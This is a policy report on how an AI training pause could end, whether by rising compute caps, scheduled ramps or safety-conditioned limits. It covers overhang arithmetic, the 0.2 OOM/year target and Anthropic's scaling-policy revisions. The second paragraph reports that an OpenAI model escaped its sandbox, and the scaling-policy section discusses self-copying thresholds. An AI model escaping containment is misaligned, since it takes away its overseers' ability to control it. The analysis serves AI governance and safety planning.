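# Ending an AI pause gradually: rising compute limits, safety conditions and competition

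## What does it mean to end an AI pause gradually?

An AI pause is a halt, agreed among companies or imposed by governments, on training AI systems beyond some limit. Most people who debate pauses expect any pause to end eventually. Ending it gradually means raising the limit in steps, on a timetable or as safety work reaches agreed milestones, instead of removing it all at once. The purpose is to prevent a jump within months from the systems developers had when the pause began to much more capable ones that nobody has had time to study.

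Until 2026, people discussed this mostly in essays. That August, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused the training of its most advanced models after one of them escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment), according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It restarted within weeks. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the whole industry to accept limits until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

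### Compute, caps and better methods

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using very large quantities of text and other data. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip. Because the totals are so large, engineers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Running a model after training, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

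A compute cap is a legal or agreed maximum on the compute that goes into one training run. Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, which is what people actually worry about, but a developer can state it before training begins. Governments often learn of a model's abilities only after the developer has trained or even deployed it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. There are also few runs to watch, since only a handful of companies can train at the frontier, and they do so once or twice a year. The paper gives 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's training compute, as the level that has become standard for extra scrutiny, whereas a cap would forbid any run above its limit.

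AI capabilities keep improving even under a strict compute cap, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so a developer with ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. If the number of chips were frozen, the threefold gain would remain. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and counted those that developers could still have discovered under caps of various sizes. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although very low ones might slow it somewhat. The count does not consider that some methods help only at larger scales.

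### The overhang argument

The best-known objection to pausing is that chips would keep improving in the meantime. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called in an open letter for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, and a group of researchers, forecasters and activists then debated the idea. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the classic version of the objection. AI advances because people find better methods and because chips get faster and cheaper. A pause might slow the methods very slightly, since researchers would have fewer big models on which to test ideas, but it would not slow the chips. When it ended, every company would rush to build models on the improved hardware, and six months of progress would arrive at once. After a pause of several years, several years of progress could arrive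 at once. Gradual progress lets developers find faults in relatively simple systems before they build stronger ones, so a pause that made progress sudden would defeat its own purpose.

This stored-up growth is called overhang, or backlog. It is the gap between the largest training run developers could do and the largest the rules permit. If developers could do a run of 10^28 FLOP but the cap is 10^26, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

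Alexander treats the leap as almost automatic. The leap may hardly matter for a six-month pause, since he reports that most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway. For a long pause, much depends on how it ends and what developers can do with a sudden surplus of chips.

### When a backlog turns into a jump

Zach Stein-Perlman addresses those two matters in *Cruxes for overhang*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He agrees that faster progress would be bad for safety, but argues that a cap leads to it only if the cap suddenly disappears or developers find a way around it, and they can then largely catch up to where they would have been. If either condition is missing, the backlog is harmless, so even an enormous backlog has no effect on the world while the cap is stable and nobody can evade it.

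Whether developers could catch up after a pause is an empirical question, and Stein-Perlman offers two simplified pictures of it. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a laboratory that stops for three years jumps back to the curve when it restarts. In the other, the laboratory resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so everything is delayed by three years and no jump occurs. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but doesn't know where, and he suggests thought experiments that would help to place it. How much weaker than GPT-4 would a model have been if someone had spent GPT-4's compute on it in 2018? Could a laboratory do a 10^28 FLOP run straight away without wasting most of the extra compute? The closer the 2018 model comes to GPT-4, the more compute alone explains progress, and the more of the lost progress a laboratory would recover on restarting.

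How quickly laboratories catch up after a pause also affects a second worry, that the leading laboratory would lose its lead. If laboratories catch up quickly, a leader that pauses alone regains most of its position after restarting. If they merely resume from where they stopped, it loses a month of lead for every month it waits. So the two standard objections, that a pause leads to a sudden jump when it ends and that the leader loses its lead, can't both fully apply to the same pause.

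History gives little guidance here. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for past cases on the grounds that nobody knows whether extremely rapid growth would follow a pause in AI. A commenter on the post examined naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011, a period that includes the treaties limiting warships between the world wars. The figures seem to show an overhang for the United States navy in those years, and perhaps for Italy's, but none for the other great powers. This is weak evidence for a general rule that rapid catch-up follows a pause.

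Stein-Perlman doubts that AI development would fully catch up after a pause, because progress builds on earlier progress. A team would do better at a training run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 the year before. Strong models also bring in revenue, investment, talent and data, and they speed up research directly. A laboratory under a freeze misses much of this, so it would probably restart from further back than its stock of chips suggests.

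AI's contribution to speeding up AI research has grown since he wrote. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration was due to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The effect on a pause is ambiguous. A freeze would deny researchers stronger AI assistants, which supports Stein-Perlman's view. But a cap on training would still let them run the assistants they already have, so they could keep finding better methods during the pause and use them once the cap rose.

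### How bad is fast progress after a delay?

If developers do catch up, the remaining question is how much worse it is to have no progress for two years and then two years' worth at once than to have the same progress spread evenly. Stein-Perlman argues for spreading it because safety researchers learn most shortly before dangerous models arrive, when they have powerful models to study and a clear idea of what dangerous ones will look like. A sudden jump shortens that period. Governments, auditors and the public also adapt more easily to a smooth rise.

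A formal model from October 2026 complicates this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the risk of being at a given capability level, which builds up with every month spent there, from the risk of moving up to a new one. Imagine a laboratory that holds its model at one level for some months while its compute keeps growing. It takes on extra risk while it waits, equal to the length of the pause times the monthly hazard of the model it is holding. After it restarts, it has more compute than it would have had at each later level, so it passes through those levels faster and spends less time exposed at each. The change in total risk is the first quantity minus the second:

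change in risk = (length of pause × hazard at the held level) − (exposure saved after restarting)

The time spent at each later level shrinks by the fraction C / (e^(γt) + C), where γ is the growth rate of compute, t is the moment at which the laboratory would have reached that level without pausing, and C is the growth in research capacity during the pause. A longer pause makes C larger, so the laboratory passes through later levels faster. In the paper's worked case, a pause that begins before month 12.8 lowers total risk, and one that begins after it raises total risk. Catching up makes the early pause worthwhile, although the overhang argument treats it as a danger.

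The result depends on the paper's assumption that the risk at any moment is proportional to how fast the laboratory moves up, so that going twice as fast for half as long adds up to the same risk. If that risk grew with the square of speed, doubling the speed would double the total over the same climb, and a rapid catch-up could do more harm than the pause had prevented. The paper identifies this as the case where the overhang worry applies. It seems plausible that risk does rise faster than speed, since testing, security work and public rules all take time that a compressed schedule doesn't leave, but the paper assumes a relation between the two without measuring it. Ending the pause gradually would help limit the harm if risk does rise faster than speed.

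### Four ways for a pause to end

A pause can end when the compute cap is removed on a set date, when the cap rises on a schedule, when it rises as safety conditions are met, or when the agreement behind the pause collapses. The rest of this report covers the scheduled and conditional rises, compares them with removing the cap on a set date, and treats collapse as a risk to both.

The 2023 open letter implied **removal on a date**, with a six-month pause followed by a return to normal development. This is simple to write into a law or an agreement, and everyone knows when the pause ends. But it also lets all the delayed training runs start at once, and gives companies a reason to prepare their largest possible runs for the first permitted day.

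A scheduled rise, or ramp, raises the cap by a planned amount each year instead of removing it all at once. The rate is usually expressed in orders of magnitude (OOM), and 0.2 OOM a year is about 58% annual growth. Stein-Perlman recommended something like this in AI Impacts. He advised anyone designing a cap to think about when it will end and what comes after, and he preferred either safety audits of training runs or a gradually increasing cap to one that simply ends after a while. A ramp shrinks the backlog only if the cap rises faster than the size of run that developers could otherwise manage. The cap also rises on schedule whether or not safety research has kept up.

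**A conditional rise** ties each increase to evidence. Pachocki's proposed limits are one example, since developers would cross them only after safety work had reached a concrete milestone. Another is the cap in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which would limit the capability of the models companies may use to automate AI research and could rise over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, and prefers this to caps on compute. Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and he says it will wait longer if safety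 progress falls short.

A pause with conditions for ending it won't necessarily end gradually, though. Stein-Perlman lists "the condition is met" among the ways a ceiling could disappear overnight. If one milestone lifts the whole cap, the backlog is released just as it would be if the cap expired on a fixed date. A conditional pause ends gradually only if each milestone raises the cap by a limited amount.

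A pause **collapses** when it ends in a way nobody planned. A government may repeal the cap because attitudes have changed or a rival country has made a startling advance, or a court may strike it down. Companies may move abroad or hide their training runs, and hiding gets easier as the world's total compute grows and a run of any given size stands out less. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that as countries outside it caught up, pressure to lift it quickly would mount, making a gradual lifting hard to carry out. Matthew Barnett expected an indefinite pause either to collapse, releasing its overhang, or to require ever harsher international pressure to maintain.

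In an email that Alexander printed in Astral Codex Ten, Stein-Perlman also argued that planners might accept a large backlog because they expect developers never to use it. On this view, the pause would last until very advanced AI arrives, with the final progress coming from better methods or a small permitted growth in compute. But if the United States saw China catching up and ended the pause early, developers would be able to use the whole backlog. A slow ramp that works well while it lasts may therefore do the most damage if it is abandoned.

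## Can a compute cap that rises on a schedule clear the backlog?

How long a rising cap takes to clear the backlog, if it clears it at all, depends on three numbers. Let g be the yearly growth of the largest feasible run in OOM, P the length of the pause in years, and r the ramp rate after the pause. Suppose that on the day the pause begins the cap equals the largest feasible run, so there is no backlog yet, and that it stays there until the restart. The feasible run goes on growing in the meantime, so

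backlog at restart = g × P

After the restart both quantities grow. The feasible run gains g a year and the cap gains r, so the gap narrows by r − g a year:

backlog t years after restart = gP − (r − g)t

Setting this to zero gives the time the ramp needs:

years to clear the backlog = gP / (r − g)

If r equals g the backlog never shrinks, and if r is below g it grows.

### A four-year pause, worked through

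If a pause lasts four years and the largest feasible run grows 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or about threefold, the backlog at restart is 2 OOM, so developers could do a run 100 times larger than the rules permit. A cap that then rises 1.0 OOM a year (tenfold) gains 0.5 OOM a year on the feasible run and clears the backlog in four years. A cap that rises 0.7 OOM a year (fivefold) gains only 0.2 OOM a year and takes ten years to clear it. If the cap rises only 0.4 OOM a year, the backlog grows, reaching 3 OOM ten years after the restart.

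The table gives the largest run developers could legally do under each rule, in OOM above the level at which the pause began.

| Rule after the pause | At restart | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap removed on one day | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Cap rises 1.0 OOM a year | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Cap rises 0.7 OOM a year | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Cap rises 0.4 OOM a year | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

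Rearranging the formula gives the rate at which the cap must rise to clear the backlog in T years: r = g(1 + P/T). To clear it in as many years as the pause lasted, however long that was, the cap must rise twice as fast as feasible runs grow. If clearing it takes twice as long as the pause, the cap must rise one and a half times as fast. So if feasible runs keep to their old trend, any cap that clears the backlog must rise faster than the growth the pause was meant to stop.

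The ramp doesn't have to clear the whole backlog, however. Before the pause, developers were used to increasing compute by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, so a planner might reasonably remove the cap once the backlog is down to that size. In the example, this shortens the ramp of 0.7 OOM a year from ten years to seven and a half.

### Compared with lifting the cap in one day

Without a ramp, developers could do a run 100 times larger on the first day it was allowed and about 300 times larger within a year. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* calls catch-up growth inevitable at that point. Stein-Perlman's doubts about how fully laboratories could catch up apply here too.

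In the example, after four years developers are 4 OOM above where they stopped, whether the cap is removed in one day or raised by 1.0 OOM a year. If risk is proportional to the speed of the climb, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes, both paths carry the same total risk, and the ramp gains only time to prepare. Suppose instead that each year's risk grows with the square of that year's climb, and that developers use everything the rules allow. Removing the cap in one day then leads to a climb of 2.5 OOM in the first year and 0.5 in each of the next three, for 7.0 units of risk. The ramp leads to four climbs of 1.0 OOM, for 4.0 units. The square is only an illustration, but the case for a fast ramp over simple removal depends on risk rising more than proportionally with speed.

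### How fast would feasible runs grow during a pause?

A slowly rising cap can clear the backlog if growth in feasible compute has also slowed. Suppose the pause cuts that growth, g, from 0.5 to 0.2 OOM a year because companies stop building ever larger training clusters. After four years the backlog is 0.8 OOM instead of 2, and a cap rising 0.4 OOM a year clears it in another four. If g had stayed at 0.5, the same cap would never clear the backlog because feasible compute would grow faster than the cap.

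Recent trends give an estimate of how fast compute would be growing before a pause. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM. That rate reflects the runs developers chose to do, and the chips available to them have grown more slowly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 0.5 OOM. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. Training runs can outgrow the stock of chips for a while if they last longer or use a bigger share of it. Longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 once runs stop lengthening, unless developers add chips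 faster.

The effect of a pause on g is much less certain. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that splits the growth in frontier training compute between more chips per cluster (1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). These multiply to about 3.6, short of the fivefold annual growth since 2020, so the split is rough. If a pause left only the growth from faster chips, g would fall to about 0.15.

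It probably wouldn't remove them entirely. Companies also buy chips to run the models they already have, and Heffernan reports that inference will take about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. A cap on training gives them no reason to stop buying chips for inference, and they could switch much of that hardware back to training when the pause ends. However, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports an Epoch AI estimate that capacity for training may grow more slowly than capacity for inference. In the year to mid-2026, the total capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 4.6-fold when measured by their ability to serve agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), but only 2.6-fold, or about 0.4 OOM, when measured by peak 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips owe much of their advantage in inference to faster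 and larger memory. A build-out driven by inference might therefore add less to the largest feasible training run than the 4.6-fold growth suggests, though 0.4 OOM is still twice the 0.2 in the favourable example.

OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 offers a small hint in the same direction, though it was too short to show what companies would build over four years. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* sums up the company's own chart of that period as showing that the compute "moved rather than stopped".

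Growth could also slow without any pause. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying its results, because the company has to build data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2 times a year. On that trend it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but with the longer lead times Epoch AI expects it around 2035, which roughly halves the growth rate. Epoch AI adds that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their chips.

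These limits matter for long ramps, because g can't stay at 0.5 for ever. In the ten-year example, the cap meets the largest feasible run at ten million times its size when the pause began. Heffernan puts the recent gain in computing performance per dollar at about 49% a year. Even if that continued for all fourteen years of pause and ramp, developers would need to spend nearly 40,000 times as much on a single run, which nobody could finance. Growth would have to slow well before then, so the backlog would clear sooner. The calculation can allow for this by using one growth rate for the pause and another for the ramp. The backlog is then the first rate times P, and each year the cap gains r minus the second rate on the feasible run. If growth is 0.5 during the pause and 0.2 afterwards, a ramp of 0.7 OOM a year clears the 2 OOM backlog in four years, compared with ten if growth stays at 0.5.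 A ramp of 0.4 clears it in ten years, whereas with growth at 0.5 it never would.

A planner who wants a ramp slower than the old trend therefore needs a reason to expect slower growth in chips. Growth could slow because of a shortage of money or power, or because of a limit on new data centres in the same agreement as the cap. Without such a slowdown, the slow ramp keeps adding to the backlog.

### OpenAI's statements of 2023

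In February 2023 OpenAI raised the idea of limiting the growth of AI without stopping it. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said it might become important "at some point" for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute they use to create new models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company reasoned that a slower transition would be easier to make safe and that society would need time to adapt even if the technical problems were solved.

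In May, Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever returned to the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This limit applied to capability instead of compute. Capability is closer to what people worry about but much harder to measure, though they thought tracking compute and energy use could do much to make such a body workable. They opposed an outright stop, arguing that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, more and more groups are building it, and stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime.

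Neither statement gave a rate, and neither was binding. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a press figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, imply that the compute used for OpenAI's flagship models grew about 0.5 OOM a year over the three and a half years between the two models. The growth wasn't steady. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports a drop from one flagship to the next.

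### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* appeared that spring on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. It proposed that all nations, organisations and individuals keep the growth of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 to 2050, which is a doubling every 18 months or a hundredfold increase per decade. The figure came from a suggestion by Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. It was also roughly the growth rate before AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The post put growth in 2023 at 0.5 OOM a year, so under the cap training runs would take 25 years to grow as much as they otherwise would in ten.

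The post models its target on the 2°C climate target. It deliberately names no policy for reaching the target and no single justification for it, so that people who disagree about both can still support the same number. Its closest thing to an argument for the pace is that economies need five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT, so going faster would bring little benefit.

A growth rate also needs a starting point. The post takes the largest run of 2022 as 10^24 FLOP and lets the limit rise from there:

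log10(limit in year Y) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

It gives a limit for every year from 2020 to 2050, of which these are a selection.

| Year | Largest permitted run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2029 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2030 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2037 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 2050 | 4.0 × 10^29 |

The post starts the schedule on 1 January 2022, a date that had already passed, so nobody could move it by waiting. Starting on the day negotiators agree the limit would let anyone who wanted a looser limit get one by stalling. With runs growing 0.5 OOM a year and the limit only 0.2, each year of delay would raise the limit by 0.3 OOM in every later year, which doubles it.

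The post suggests measuring a training run by its "effective training footprint". A model with random initial settings has a footprint of zero, and training adds the FLOP it uses. A developer who starts from an existing model must include that model's footprint, and a system of several models has the sum of their footprints. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given performance by some factor, the developer multiplies the footprint by that factor. So a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and another 2 × 10^23 to fine-tune, with methods three times as efficient as before, would have a footprint of 3.6 × 10^24. The efficiency rule turns a limit on physical compute into a limit on effective compute, but it is by far the hardest to apply because someone has to measure the gain from each new method.

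The other rules also leave a gap for distillation, which means training a small model on text that a large one wrote. The small model doesn't start from the large one's settings. For distilled models, Keep the Future Human, a later proposal for hard limits on AI, counts the training compute of both models.

### How far real runs have passed the target

OpenAI had already overshot the target when the post appeared. The post estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP and calculates that under the target OpenAI could not have released it until 29 March 2029, six years after it did. On Epoch AI's lower estimate of 2 × 10^25, the date would be around the middle of 2028. Either way, the target amounted to a multi-year ban on models larger than GPT-4, during which the economy would absorb existing models.

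The gap has since grown much wider. The limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 80 times as much. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or 10^27 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 160 times the limit, or 2.2 OOM, and the schedule wouldn't allow a run of that size until 2037. This figure is second-hand and OpenAI's exact number isn't public, but an error of a factor of two would shift the date by only a year and a half.

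The training runs developers could do exceed the target by more than the runs they have already done. Brockman called Astra OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, which also reports plans for 400,000. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin would be able to do more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size every month. The target would still forbid even one such run then. An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated that planned data-centre campuses could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, or 250 to 7,500 times the target's limit for that year.

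### Objections from the 2023 replies

In the first substantive reply, a commenter wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the limit only kept pace with chips, the backlog would stay the same size, and someone could use it to rush ahead and build something much better than anyone else's. The commenter described AI's share of the world's computing as an S-shaped climb. At first the share is small and constant, so AI's compute grows as fast as computing in general. It then grows much faster as companies spend more on AI, and returns to the general rate once the share is large and stable. Never making this climb would leave a permanent backlog, but making it at full speed may bring dangerous systems too early, so the commenter proposed slowing growth below its current rate while gradually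 closing the gap.

Another commenter answered that the target already does this, since it doubles every 18 months and Moore's law takes two years. That is true, but Moore's law is about 0.15 OOM a year, so the target gains only 0.05 OOM a year on it. If the world had adopted the target in 2026, with the largest feasible run no bigger than Astra's and growing only as fast as Moore's law, the backlog of 2.2 OOM would take 44 years to clear. When the target expired in 2050, developers could still do a run ten times larger than the limit. On some measures, GPU performance alone grows faster than the target. The post assumes that it takes longer than 18 months to double, but Heffernan cites a 2026 study in which Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.43 years, or about 17 months, for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic.

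Another answer is to accept the backlog and raise the cap slowly. The compute needed for transformative AI (systems that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) may not be far above what developers already use. If so, a fast ramp is a greater danger than the backlog, and stopping defectors from using the backlog may be easier than making such systems safe in a hurry. This is a serious argument for a slow ramp, but it means no longer claiming that the ramp clears the backlog, and relying on enforcement for as long as the backlog exists.

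Another commenter thought almost nobody would sign. The limit started below GPT-4, so anyone without a model of that size would be accepting second-class status until 2029 while OpenAI kept GPT-4. One reply was that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had held even though it let five countries keep their weapons. The commenter disagreed with the comparison because those five could threaten everyone else, and GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. The post's author replied that a target is not a treaty, and that the 2°C climate goal had helped coordination despite similar problems.

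A legal cap would need a defined starting point. If it starts at the largest training run anyone has done, companies that haven't trained a model that large still can, but the leaders have an incentive to raise the starting point with larger runs before the deadline. Basing the cap on the largest run as of a past date removes that incentive, but it leaves some companies with models that their competitors may not match for years. A cap based on 2022 would be even harder to win support for, because by 2026 the newest models of several companies would exceed it.

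The last objection was that nothing in the schedule depends on safety. One commenter preferred a moratorium until researchers had made measured progress in understanding AI systems, and pointed out that the climate targets don't allow a fixed rise in temperature every decade. The author replied that the target would in effect be a moratorium, since GPT-4 was already six years ahead of the schedule. But that moratorium would end in 2029 whatever researchers had learned by then. The climate comparison also fails because the 2°C target limits total warming, while the schedule limits only the rate of growth, to 0.2 OOM a year. By 2050 it would permit a training run 400,000 times larger than the largest of 2022, even if nobody had found a way to make such a system safe.

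## What if the cap rises only when safety conditions are met?

A conditional cap addresses the last objection to the 0.2 OOM target, because it rises only when somebody shows that the next step is safe enough. Anthropic described this logic in 2023 as "if-then": if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place.

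### The steps of a conditional pause

Designers first choose a threshold, which can be an amount of compute, an ability such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or an estimated level of risk. Developers then test models often enough that none gets far past the threshold between tests, and they stop training when a test shows that a model has reached it. The rules also have to state what evidence permits the next step. That might be safeguards that outside experts have tried and failed to break, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone also has to judge the evidence, whether the developer itself, outside assessors, a regulator or a council of governments.

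Most proposals describe the threshold in some detail and give much less on the evidence and the judge.

A company can plan its data centres around a schedule because it knows the cap for every future year, but under a conditional cap it doesn't know whether or when the next rise will come.

### Adding a speed limit

Conditions and schedules can work together. The condition settles whether the cap may rise, and a speed limit settles how quickly. Suppose each pass raises the cap by 0.5 OOM and the speed limit is 1.0 OOM a year. Suppose also that researchers can gather the evidence for one step only by studying models from the step before. Each step then takes six months because of the speed limit, or longer if the evidence takes longer:

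ramp rate = size of step / (evidence time or six months, whichever is longer)

In the earlier example, where feasible runs grow 0.5 OOM a year, the cap can rise at the full 1.0 OOM a year and clear the backlog in four years if the safety evidence for each step takes three months. If the evidence takes 18 months, the cap rises only 0.33 OOM a year and the backlog keeps growing. At one year per step, the backlog stays the same size. A conditional cap therefore clears a backlog only if safety evidence arrives fast enough for the cap to rise faster than feasible runs grow, which its designers cannot guarantee.

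The speed limit also has to reset at each pass. If it ran from the day of the restart, unused increases would accumulate while developers waited, and a first pass after three years could raise the cap by 3 OOM at once.

### Anthropic's promise to stop, and its withdrawal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, was the first such policy from a major AI company. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic put its own models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep running without help. Abilities that someone could add after training for less than 1% of the training cost also counted.

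Anthropic promised to test its models during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. Because a model can pass the warning threshold between tests, Anthropic aimed to set that threshold at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model is just under the threshold at one test and has four times the effective compute by the next. It would then be at two-thirds of the dangerous level, a margin of 1.5 times, if Anthropic has judged that level correctly.

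If the alarm sounded and the security measures for the next level were ready, training could continue. If they weren't, Anthropic would stop training and analyse the model. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could resume after writing a better one and amending the policy. Otherwise it had to define the next level in full and put the security measures for it in place. If a model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and consider deleting them. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to stop.

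Anthropic judged its own compliance with the policy. Its board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The company could also loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

In 2024 the company lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. It also stopped treating self-copying as an automatic trigger for level 3, because it concluded that the abilities it had first specified did not require those safeguards. That change may well have been right, but a company that can revise a threshold as its models approach it can't easily prove to outsiders that it had good reasons.

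Version 3, from February 2026, went much further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, though it did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

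Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors do have or will soon have such a model, and all of them can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The policy requires no delay in the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4 of the policy, from July.

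Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any laboratory's safety commitments as worthless. The episode is at least good evidence that unilateral conditional pauses are hard to sustain. Anthropic had unusually strong stated reasons to keep its commitment to one, but gave it up after two and a half years, before competitors had forced it to.

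### Prohibitions until the problem is solved

Two proposals would apply to everyone and set much stricter conditions for lifting the restrictions. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it.

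The second condition is public support rather than a technical test, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. The statement is a few lines long and doesn't specify how to measure consensus or support, or who would declare that the conditions had been met. Like the 0.2 OOM target, it leaves out detail so that more people can agree to it.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, is much more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models. The agreement would also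 ban research that advances towards superintelligence through better methods or makes compliance harder to verify.

The upper limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and roughly a thousandth of the press figure for GPT-6 Astra. The paper gives two reasons for setting it so low. The first is that nobody knows what scale of training would bring dangerous abilities, and a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. The second is that by the time an agreement took effect, a training run of that size would probably produce a more capable model than it does today.

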